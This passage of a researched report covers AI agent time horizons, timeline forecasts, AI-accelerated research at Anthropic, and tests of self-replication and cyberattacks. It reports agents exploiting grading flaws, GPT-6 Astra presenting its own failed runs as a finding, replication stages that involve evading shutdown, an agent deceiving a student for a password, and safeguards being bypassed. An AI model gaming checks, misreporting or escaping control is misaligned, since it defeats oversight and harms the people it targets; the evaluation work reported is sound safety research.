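| Standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Only successes on tasks under 15 minutes | 9 h |
| Correction for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks, with the same correction | 5 h 20 min |

Some tasks are public, so a model might have seen them in training. Leaving them out barely changed most models' 50% horizons but cut Claude Opus 4.6's by 40%, mainly because it had done so well on a handful of public research-engineering tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. METR suspects the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

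Human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Many of the longest recorded times are probably too high, which inflates the horizons of the best agents. METR tried to correct for this by adding more random errors to the times, measuring how the horizon changed, and extrapolating backwards to estimate the horizon without the original errors. It stresses that the result is very uncertain.

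Other corrections raise the horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found horizons 28–47% higher after accounting for people who tried a task and failed. If half the experts fail a task, it is harder than the times of those who succeeded suggest.

These corrections change estimates of an agent's horizon much more than estimates of how fast horizons are growing. ErnestScribbler's doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same number leaves their growth rate unchanged. The lowest and highest figures in the table for Claude Opus 4.6 differ by a factor of 2.2, or about four months of progress on the faster trend. The growth rate could be biased, however, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people. Their times would then understate how long those tasks take a typical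 expert, and the true trend would be steeper. ErnestScribbler could not check this without more data from METR.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether equal multiples of human time represent equal progress. Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so extending an agent's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 6 minutes. The rapid growth measured since 2024 therefore began in this easier range, which may account for some of the apparent acceleration. The best agents passed 30 minutes in early 2025, so the easier range can't explain their progress since then.

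Cheating complicates the scoring too. METR searches by hand and with language models for runs that exploited a flaw in the grading program, and several reviewers then decide whether to change the scores. It also removed or rewrote tasks that made cheating easy. These decisions require some judgement, and they affect the results most on long tasks, where each run is a large part of the evidence.

### Clean tasks and poor judgement

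Even a perfectly measured horizon would apply only to the kind of task METR uses, which is self-contained, precisely specified and scored by a program. Agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with horizons of very different lengths. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

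The people METR times also start each task without background knowledge, like new employees. Suppose an outside contractor takes two hours to repair a fault in the clinic's booking system, but the programmer who built the system needs only 20 minutes. METR would call this a two-hour task, but an agent that completed it would save the clinic 20 minutes of its programmer's time.

Recent acceleration also seems strongest where programs can check the answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check. One would expect this pattern if reinforcement learning caused much of the acceleration.

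METR's November update tests some of the missing abilities. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, there was some progress at designing evaluations. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar".

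These tasks are too few to give a doubling time for judgement. In METR's June test, Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, but it showed the same weakness on an open-ended research task, where it chose poor measures of success and prioritised the wrong information. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks.

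### Agents on real work

Epoch AI tested agents on its employees' work, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research. Its staff graded the results by hand, using the standards they apply to one another. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models in the October 2026 round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

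Even so, every submission would have needed revision or rejection, and the requirements they missed were often the difficult ones. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. An employee who relied on the report would have had to discover the error and repeat the experiment.

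In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the trial in November with newer models. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The trial may make agents look slightly worse than they are, because Epoch had already removed a basic charting task that Fable 5.1 could usually complete at the first attempt and that Epoch now partly automates.

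OpenAI has measured how agents perform on its researchers' own assignments. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 November, estimates that in October agents completed without help 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that results varied greatly by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

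A success rate of 46% on these tasks suggests a 50% horizon of about three hours, far below the horizon of a working week reported for METR's tasks. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's researchers choose what to delegate and may judge success more strictly than a program would. In an earlier report with the same main title, OpenAI (2026) announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent can complete some tasks of that length and still fail at most of the shorter ones that researchers give it.

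*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the gap is much larger at 80% success. Naam uses company data to estimate a real-work horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, and finds that extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times higher. But Naam infers those extrapolations from scores on other benchmarks, which may exaggerate the difference. If GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is about 4 hours, as the earlier calculation suggests, it is 15 times the 16 minutes Naam estimates for OpenAI.

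If the horizon on real work stayed 15 times shorter than on METR's tasks, agents would reach any given horizon on real work about 14 months later at a 3.6-month doubling time, or 27 months later at a seven-month one. Naam finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. OpenAI's figures at lower reliability suggest faster progress. On a logistic curve with a slope between 0.6 and 1, an increase in success from 23% to 46% corresponds to a horizon three to six times longer, or a doubling time of roughly three to five months. That would be close to METR's trend, provided that the researchers delegated similar work in both months. Agents at OpenAI may therefore be improving at hard assignments about as fast as METR's chart suggests, but more slowly at doing work reliably enough to be left unchecked.

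## Forecasts of autonomous agents and how earlier ones fared

Few forecasters try to say when planning, memory and tools will work together. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, came close in the essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that chatbots lacked a few specific abilities: absorbing the background to a job as a new employee does, thinking about a problem for days, and using a computer. He called adding these abilities "unhobbling" and thought it could produce something like a remote colleague by 2027.

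Most other forecasters predict a proxy for autonomous agents, usually the automation of AI companies' own work. The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), uses two. The first is an Automated Coder, AI so good at coding that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to code. The second is a Superhuman AI Researcher, AI that a company would choose to rely on alone over the best human researchers working without AI. Either would have to plan, remember and use tools over long projects. But programs can check much of this work, so a company could automate its coding while agents still failed at tasks such as running a clinic.

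Surveys and prediction markets usually cover broader milestones. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues reviewed these surveys and markets for the research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The table compares some figures from their review with those of three AI Futures forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead. Date ranges in brackets run from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

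| Forecaster | Made in | Milestone | Median or range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 | Survey |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines can do every occupation | 2116 | Survey |
| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | AI resembling a remote colleague | By 2027 | Extrapolation of trends |
| Metaculus users | Early 2026 | General AI, as the site defines it | About 2033 | Pooled predictions |
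| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 (January 2027–April 2030) | Model and judgement |
| Halstead | August 2026 | Automated Coder | January 2029 (January 2027–January 2050) | Model and judgement |
| Lifland | August 2026 | Automated Coder | January 2030 (June 2027–October 2070) | Model and judgement |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Company target |
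| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | Several extrapolations |

The 2026 forecasts from the AI Futures Project assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. They are therefore estimates of what is technically possible, and a treaty or new law could make them wrong even if the modelling is sound.

### Inside the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates a leading AI company whose progress depends on its computing power, its human staff, and how much AI adds to their work. These inputs determine effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in software. If a new method halves the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, effective compute doubles. Data support only some of the model's settings, and the forecasters acknowledge that the rest are intuitive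 guesses.

In the model, AI first takes over coding, until it becomes an Automated Coder. It then catches up with the best people in "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, which makes it a Superhuman AI Researcher. After that, AI improves itself without human researchers. In some simulations it reaches superintelligence within months, while in others progress stalls until the company gets more computing power.

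In the original version, the forecasters estimated when an Automated Coder would arrive by extending the trend in METR's time horizons and guessing what horizon such a system would need. In December 2025, Kokotajlo was unsure whether a horizon of a month at 80% reliability would be enough or whether the system would need one of a hundred years.

The shape of the trend matters just as much. The forecasters reason that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so growth must at some point become faster than exponential. Under that assumption, Kokotajlo's settings predicted an Automated Coder in 2029. With plain exponential growth, the predicted date was 2034, or 2030 if the horizon doubled every four months, as it seemed to be doing at the time.

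In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra suggests how such an upward bend could happen. A team can split a year-long software project into parts, though several people can't usefully divide an hour of debugging. If most long projects are collections of shorter ones, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage projects of any size, with some agents assigning work to others. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task.

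### Extrapolating uplift

Uplift is how much faster people work with AI than without it. A programmer with an uplift of 2 does two days' work in one. In 2025, Kokotajlo wanted to extrapolate uplift but lacked the data. By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred this method because they found it easier to say what uplift an Automated Coder implies than what time horizon it implies.

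An uplift of 1 means that AI adds nothing, so they subtract 1 and assume that the remainder grows exponentially. The time until an Automated Coder arrives is then

t = D × log₂((U_AC − 1) / (U₀ − 1)),

where U₀ is today's uplift, U_AC is the uplift at which an Automated Coder exists, and D is the doubling time of uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2 today, 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of 5 months. Uplift minus 1 would have to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. That gives May 2028. Changing one estimate at a time shows how much each matters.

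| Uplift today | Uplift of an Automated Coder | Doubling time | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 4 | 20 | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 1.2 | 20 | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 2 | 32 | 5 months | September 2028 |
| 2 | 20 | 3.6 months | November 2027 |

Estimates of today's productivity uplift from AI differ widely. A METR study found a factor of between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In an Anthropic survey in April 2026, staff reported an average of 4. METR (2026) criticised the small sample and coarse questions of an earlier Anthropic survey, cited in the company's February risk report. It also pointed to its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to similar surveys. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asks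 Anthropic to disclose the wording of the April question and how long people spent answering it.

Lifland and colleagues also used Anthropic's surveys to estimate the doubling time. Reported uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 had grown twelvefold, doubling about every two months. They lengthened this to 3.5 months because the model Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-run trend. They accept that staff probably exaggerate, but argue that the exaggeration would have to be growing to produce such a rise. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought uplift was growing more slowly.

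### When AI speeds up its own development

The full model adds a feedback loop that the simple formula leaves out. As AI automates research, it speeds up the development of better AI, which automates more research. The model also includes two things that weaken this loop. Faster coding eventually leaves researchers waiting for computing power to run their experiments, and each improvement makes the next one harder to find.

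Once AI has taken over research, the outcome depends largely on b, the time that each doubling of AI's research uplift takes divided by the time the previous one took. If the first doubling takes a time T, then n doublings take

T × (1 + b + b² + … + bⁿ⁻¹).

With b = 0.7, roughly the value in the model behind *AI 2027*, five doublings take 2.8T, and infinitely many would take only 3.3T. This is the mathematical form of an "intelligence explosion", although the model also limits intelligence. With b = 1.2, five doublings take 7.4T, and each takes longer than the last. The 2025 model's median b was 1.2, counting only improvements in research taste, but b was below 1 in 38% of its simulations. More computing power would speed up progress in either case.

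During 2025, the group moved its forecasts to later dates, mainly because it modelled this feedback more carefully. With Lifland's settings, the new model put full automation of coding about five years later than the old one did. Two of those years came from expecting less help from AI before coding was fully automated, and one from counting computing power for experiments. The group had also implicitly assumed in the old model that improvements would not get harder to find.

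### The April and August revisions

Over the next eight months, the forecast dates became earlier again. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. They had shortened their estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5 because of METR's enlarged test and results for newer models. Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, also cut the horizon required at 80% reliability from three years to one. With a 4-month doubling time and plain exponential growth, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

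In August, Kokotajlo's median moved to November 2027 and Lifland's to January 2030. The group could now anchor the model to time horizons, uplift or revenue, and found it somewhat encouraging that all three gave similar dates. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs.

The horizon method can still give much later dates when growth stays exponential. If GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is about 4 hours, reaching a working year of 2,000 hours takes nine doublings. Counting from November 2026, nine doublings of 3.6 months each would end in mid-2029.

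### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From August to October 2026, a METR team spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes about fifteen interviews with staff and a review of internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

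The published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

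The cause of the current acceleration is harder to establish than its speed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic said could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. METR does not accept payment for such work, but Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that Anthropic supplied the data while preparing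 to sell shares to the public.

METR's access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, Anthropic stated publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In its private report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

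### From faster progress to faster researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why, drawing on METR's public report without having worked on it or seen the redacted parts. Effective compute grows through more training compute and through better software. Suppose that each normally contributes half of the growth. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve three times as fast for the total to double:

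0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.

Better software in turn requires both researchers' labour (L) and computing power for experiments (C). In a simple model where the two matter equally, the rate of software progress is proportional to √(L × C), so tripling it through labour alone takes 3² = 9 times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra gets a range of 4 to 9, then raises the estimate to about 10 because ideas have become harder to find during the months of faster progress. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12.

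These figures depend heavily on METR's estimate. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes it 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72 times as fast. Cotra's steps then give a labour uplift of about 6 before the adjustment for harder ideas, compared with 2.7 using the all-developer estimate of 1.4.

Google DeepMind, in contrast to Anthropic, reported in October 2026 that its internal capability index had risen steadily, with no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to the news site Decrypt. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Both companies' findings could be correct, since Anthropic may have sped up more. But DeepMind's position has become less clear. In an interview published in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major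 factor in recent gains, according to The News International.

OpenAI, which announced its "automated research intern" in September, aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A target is weak evidence about timing, because a company may choose a date to motivate staff or attract investors. Still, OpenAI's target is later than the AI Futures Project's newest forecast.

### The November revision

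In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published five days after METR's report, all the contributors expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. The report was the largest single reason for that forecast. The contributors also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

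The forecast date varied with the method. A straight-line extrapolation of the recent improvement in research taste gave July or September 2027. Anthropic's chart of how much of its research AI had automated pointed to late 2027. Extrapolating self-reported uplift gave mid-2028.

The earliest date, February 2027, came from the AI Futures Model. Half of the simulations reached a Superhuman AI Researcher by then, counting only those in which AI was speeding up progress about 1.7-fold by November 2026. The dates moved later when the forecasters also required the speed-up to be only 1.2-fold in May.

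Even the model's most aggressive settings had given such a fast November less than a 4% chance. The February date therefore comes from unusual simulations in a model that had just made a large error, and the forecasters could not say with confidence what caused that error. Most of the other methods also rely on data from Anthropic, so if the company's progress was temporary or the index exaggerates it, several estimates would be wrong together. The forecasters published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

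Tom Davidson, who has modelled this feedback since 2023, considers the METR report strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating (*Updates from METR report*, Davidson, 2026). A doubling of pace without extra computing power rules out the most severe bottlenecks that some economists had proposed. Experiments could still run short of computing power later, when AI supplies far more labour than the available chips can put to use.

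### Surveys, markets and slow adoption

The 2023 survey of AI researchers produced much later dates than these forecasts, but its answers varied greatly with small changes in wording. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for machines that can do every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain as a considered view of technology. In 2022, the corresponding dates were 2060 and 2164. The 2023 survey also predates most of the agents in use today.

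Forecasts on the site Metaculus respond to news faster. The median date for general AI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Sarma and colleagues point out that such sites need verifiable milestones, which tend to be narrower and easier to reach. A good record on short-term questions also doesn't guarantee accuracy about something that has never happened.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slow change for a different reason. Sarma and colleagues place them among sceptics who may accept rapid technical progress but expect organisations, regulators and workers to take much longer to adapt. US factories began to adopt electric power two to four decades before it raised productivity across manufacturing. By analogy, an agent able to run a clinic might appear years before clinics had changed their records,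 insurance and staffing enough to let it do so.

AI has some advantages over electric motors in how quickly it can spread. Companies can deliver it over the internet, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. But using a chatbot takes far less trust than handing a business over to AI, so ChatGPT's growth only partly supports forecasts of fast change.

Slow adoption of agents across the economy would not contradict the AI Futures Project's dates, because an AI company can use a new agent in its own research as soon as it works, without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt it. Sarma and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities can also matter before wide adoption, so evidence about productivity or employment may come too late to guide safety measures.

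### How earlier forecasts have fared

Aschenbrenner was broadly right about which parts developers would add. Models now reason at length before answering, and they outperform people on short desktop tasks. Learning the background to a job has proved harder, and most agents still depend on notes and summaries. The 2027 date has not passed, but in Epoch AI's November trial no model did any task to the standard expected of an employee.

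Several forecasts of scores on *SWE-bench Verified*, the test of fixing software bugs, were too high. *AI 2027* predicted 85% by mid-2025, but the best system scored 74.5%, according to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). Forecasters in a separate survey expected 88% by the end of 2025. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) predicted 87% by the beginning of 2026, based on estimating models' general ability from their release dates and converting that into benchmark scores. The actual figure at the end of 2025 was 81%.

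Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the rest of *AI 2027* by comparing the speed of real progress with the speed in the scenario. They estimated that progress on the numerical predictions was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and preliminary data up to July 2026 raised that to 75%. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June, as predicted in the scenario, but its annual revenue of about $20 billion slightly exceeded the predicted $18 billion. AI was helping with research less than predicted, mainly because the forecasters had overestimated how much it was already helping when they wrote the scenario.

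The grade for the time-horizon forecast depends heavily on which version of it is used. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the group's published curve, which contained an error. The qualitative predictions were more accurate than the numerical ones. *AI 2027* predicted that the agents of 2025 would be impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice, and its writers judge most such predictions to be on pace.

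According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the scenario's writers chose 2027 as the single most likely year, not as their median forecast, and Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved to 2028 by publication. FutureSearch (2025), which worked on the supporting forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did.

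In 2026, the larger errors were in the opposite direction. On 14 January, Cotra predicted that the best model would have a 50% time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be 40 hours or less. Within weeks, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra raised the forecast to over 100 hours. In November, METR's figure for GPT-6 Astra was about a working week, between the two forecasts, so the January median was too low and the revision may prove too high. However, METR had changed its tasks by then, and newer models have since appeared.

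Others also underestimated how much AI would speed up research. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Forecasting was difficult partly because the public saw only released models. Until METR published results for internal models, the public scores could be read as a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, in an otherwise unchanged trend. Kokotajlo also thought in December 2025 that benchmark progress would more likely than not slow within a year or two, but METR's time horizons have so far shown no sign of slowing.

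| Forecast | Expected | Result | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 85% on *SWE-bench Verified* by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too fast |
| Pimpale and colleagues, 2025 | 87% on the same test by early 2026 | 81% | Too fast |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | OpenAI revenue of $18 billion a year | About $20 billion | Slightly too slow |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 24-hour horizon by end of 2026 | About 40 hours by November | Too slow |
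| Cotra, weeks later | Over 100 hours by end of 2026 | About 40 hours by November | Possibly too fast |
| Greenblatt, for 2026 | Research speed-up of 1.15–1.3 | About 2 at Anthropic (1.3–3 plausible) | Probably too slow |

The errors on the bug-fixing test are the easiest to confirm because the scores are public. The evidence that forecasts for 2026 predicted too little progress comes largely from METR, which has few very long tasks and whose strongest evidence about Anthropic is secret. Even so, a forecaster who responded to the misses of 2025 by moving every date later would have done worse in 2026.

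Forecasters have also revised their dates by more than their stated uncertainty might suggest. In August 2026, Lifland gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive before June 2027. By November, Lifland thought a Superhuman AI Researcher, a more demanding milestone, would likely arrive before the end of that year.

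## Planning with tools: cyberattacks, self-copying and AI research

Developers and outside evaluators test whether AI agents can run a cyberattack without human help, self-replicate by copying themselves onto new computers and keeping the copies running, or automate AI research. Automating research is a less direct threat than the other two, but they test for it because it might speed up the arrival of every other dangerous ability. Each task is a long chain of mostly ordinary steps, such as reading instructions, setting up a server or finding out why a program crashed, and a single failure that the agent can't repair ends the attempt.

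Each chain also needs all three parts of an agent. To attack a company network, for example, an agent needs tools to connect to it, planning to decide which machine to examine next, and memory to use something it found hours earlier. The table lists the broad stages of each ability and the weaknesses that stood out in tests. Assigning a weakness to planning, memory or tools takes some judgement, because the same model does all three jobs.

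| Ability | Broad stages | What has limited agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-replication | Get money, get computing power, install a copy, keep it running | In 2023, planning and memory; by 2025, mainly the last two stages |
| Cyberattack | Study the target, find a weakness, get in, reach the goal unnoticed | Until 2026, planning across many stages; since then, avoiding detection and breaking into the best-defended systems |
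| AI research | Choose an idea, design an experiment, run it, interpret the result | Planning, especially choosing good ideas and judging results |

### Self-copying agents in 2023

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) tests for an ability called autonomous replication and adaptation. An agent has this ability if it can make money, turn money or other resources into more computing power, install its own weights and scaffold on new machines, and change its approach when a strategy fails. The definition doesn't require the agent to be able to steal its weights from its developer, because the researchers wanted the test to remain useful after a leak or a theft. They worried that an agent that met the definition might run thousands of copies of itself for years, which would make it very hard to put a limit on what it could do.

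The researchers built four agents from two versions of GPT-4 and one of Claude. All four could run commands on a computer, and three could also browse the web and delegate work to fresh copies of the model. Each agent tried each of 12 tasks once, and people graded the 48 attempts. The researchers chose tasks they considered easier than real replication. Failure would therefore suggest that an agent was far from being able to replicate, but success would not show that it could.

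Only nine attempts succeeded. All four agents found a password in a file system, two made a phone call through an online service, two looked up an election figure on Wikipedia, and one listed the BBC's most-read articles. None completed any of the other eight tasks, which included creating a Bitcoin wallet and installing an open model on a rented server.

Planning was the most visible weakness. One agent ended more than half of its unfinished tasks repeating itself instead of trying something new. Agents also misread errors, for example by attributing a fault in their own code to an invalid login. Memory was another weakness. One agent lost track of its login details partway through a task, and another did not save a key that it would need later. When agents delegated work, they often left out account details, as if the helper could already see them.

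In one test, an agent had to trick a student, who had agreed to take part, into giving up a university password. The agent took more than a hundred actions over more than a dozen subtasks, but it started by researching a different person with the same name and tailored its message to that person's interests. The model refused to continue ten times. The researchers overrode these refusals because they were testing only what the agent could do.

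Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the agents were far from being able to replicate, but warned that this gave little assurance about the next generation of models. Further training of an existing model, which is cheaper than building a new one, might also make agents more capable. The released version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained to be more helpful and less harmful, completed a few more of the tasks than an earlier version. That training may therefore have made the model a better agent for harmful tasks too, once someone got past its refusals.

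### Replication tests since 2023

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, later built a larger set of 20 replication tests called RepliBench. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows that on 11 of these tests, the best model from early 2023 succeeds less than 5% of the time, while two models from summer 2025 succeed more than 60% of the time. The tests include simplified versions of buying computing power from a cloud company and passing the identity checks that financial services require.

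An agent with an average success rate of 60% per stage can still have a very poor chance of completing the whole chain. If it had a 60% chance at each of four stages, and the stages were independent, it would complete all four 13% of the time. With 90% at two stages and 30% at the other two, the average would still be 60%, but the agent would complete the chain only 7% of the time. AISI's results look more like the second case. The leading models were good at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and to keep their access to them. One possible reason is that an agent gets slow feedback on whether it can keep a copy running, since a hosting company might take days to notice the copy and shut it down.

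AISI judged that these models were unlikely to replicate under real conditions, where they would also have to avoid detection, and it found no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to do so. But its report covers only models released up to October 2025. Since then, METR's time horizon for the best models has grown from a few hours to about a working week, so the 60% figure probably understates what current agents could do on the same tests.

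### Cyberattacks from start to finish

In cybersecurity, agents acquired the separate skills before they could combine them. AISI found that models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks in late 2023 and about half of them two years later. In 2025 it also saw a model complete a task that would normally require a person with more than ten years' experience. But in the same report, models did poorly on a cyber range, a network of computers that imitates a target and has to be attacked in a series of stages. Models increasingly completed the easiest of the first three stages but rarely completed the other two.

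Agents overcame much of this weakness during 2026. One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, imitates a small and weakly defended company network. A full attack has 32 steps and would take human experts about 20 hours, according to The Decoder. Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 28 steps in the best of its ten attempts. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the full attack, and a newer version did better in May, as Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

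On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far. The range has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in, so the agents had to find their own.

| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
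| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, May version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, May version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run |

Small gains in reliability can produce results like these. If all 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard and independent, finishing 3 attempts in 10 would require 96.3% success per step, and finishing 6 in 10 would require 98.4%. The first completed attack was also less sudden than it looked, because Opus 4.6 had already come close by number of steps completed, although it finished no complete attacks.

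Cyberattacks also suit the way developers now train agents. A login either works or fails, usually within seconds, so an agent gets the clear, quick feedback that reinforcement learning needs. Agents can also now keep going when an attempt fails. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes an assessment by OpenAI in which GPT-6 Astra worked for 29 hours before it produced a successful attack on a piece of software. When the investigators discovered that this copy of the software lacked some of the usual protections, Astra adapted the attack to the official version in another 12 hours.

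These tests are weaker evidence of how easily a member of the public could launch an attack, because AISI tested both Astra models with their cyber safeguards disabled. AISI had good reason to test that way, since by late 2025 it had found a way to bypass the safeguards of every system it had examined. But some safeguards can take much longer to bypass than others. For requests about biological weapons, AISI's experts needed 10 minutes with one model and more than 7 hours with another released six months later.

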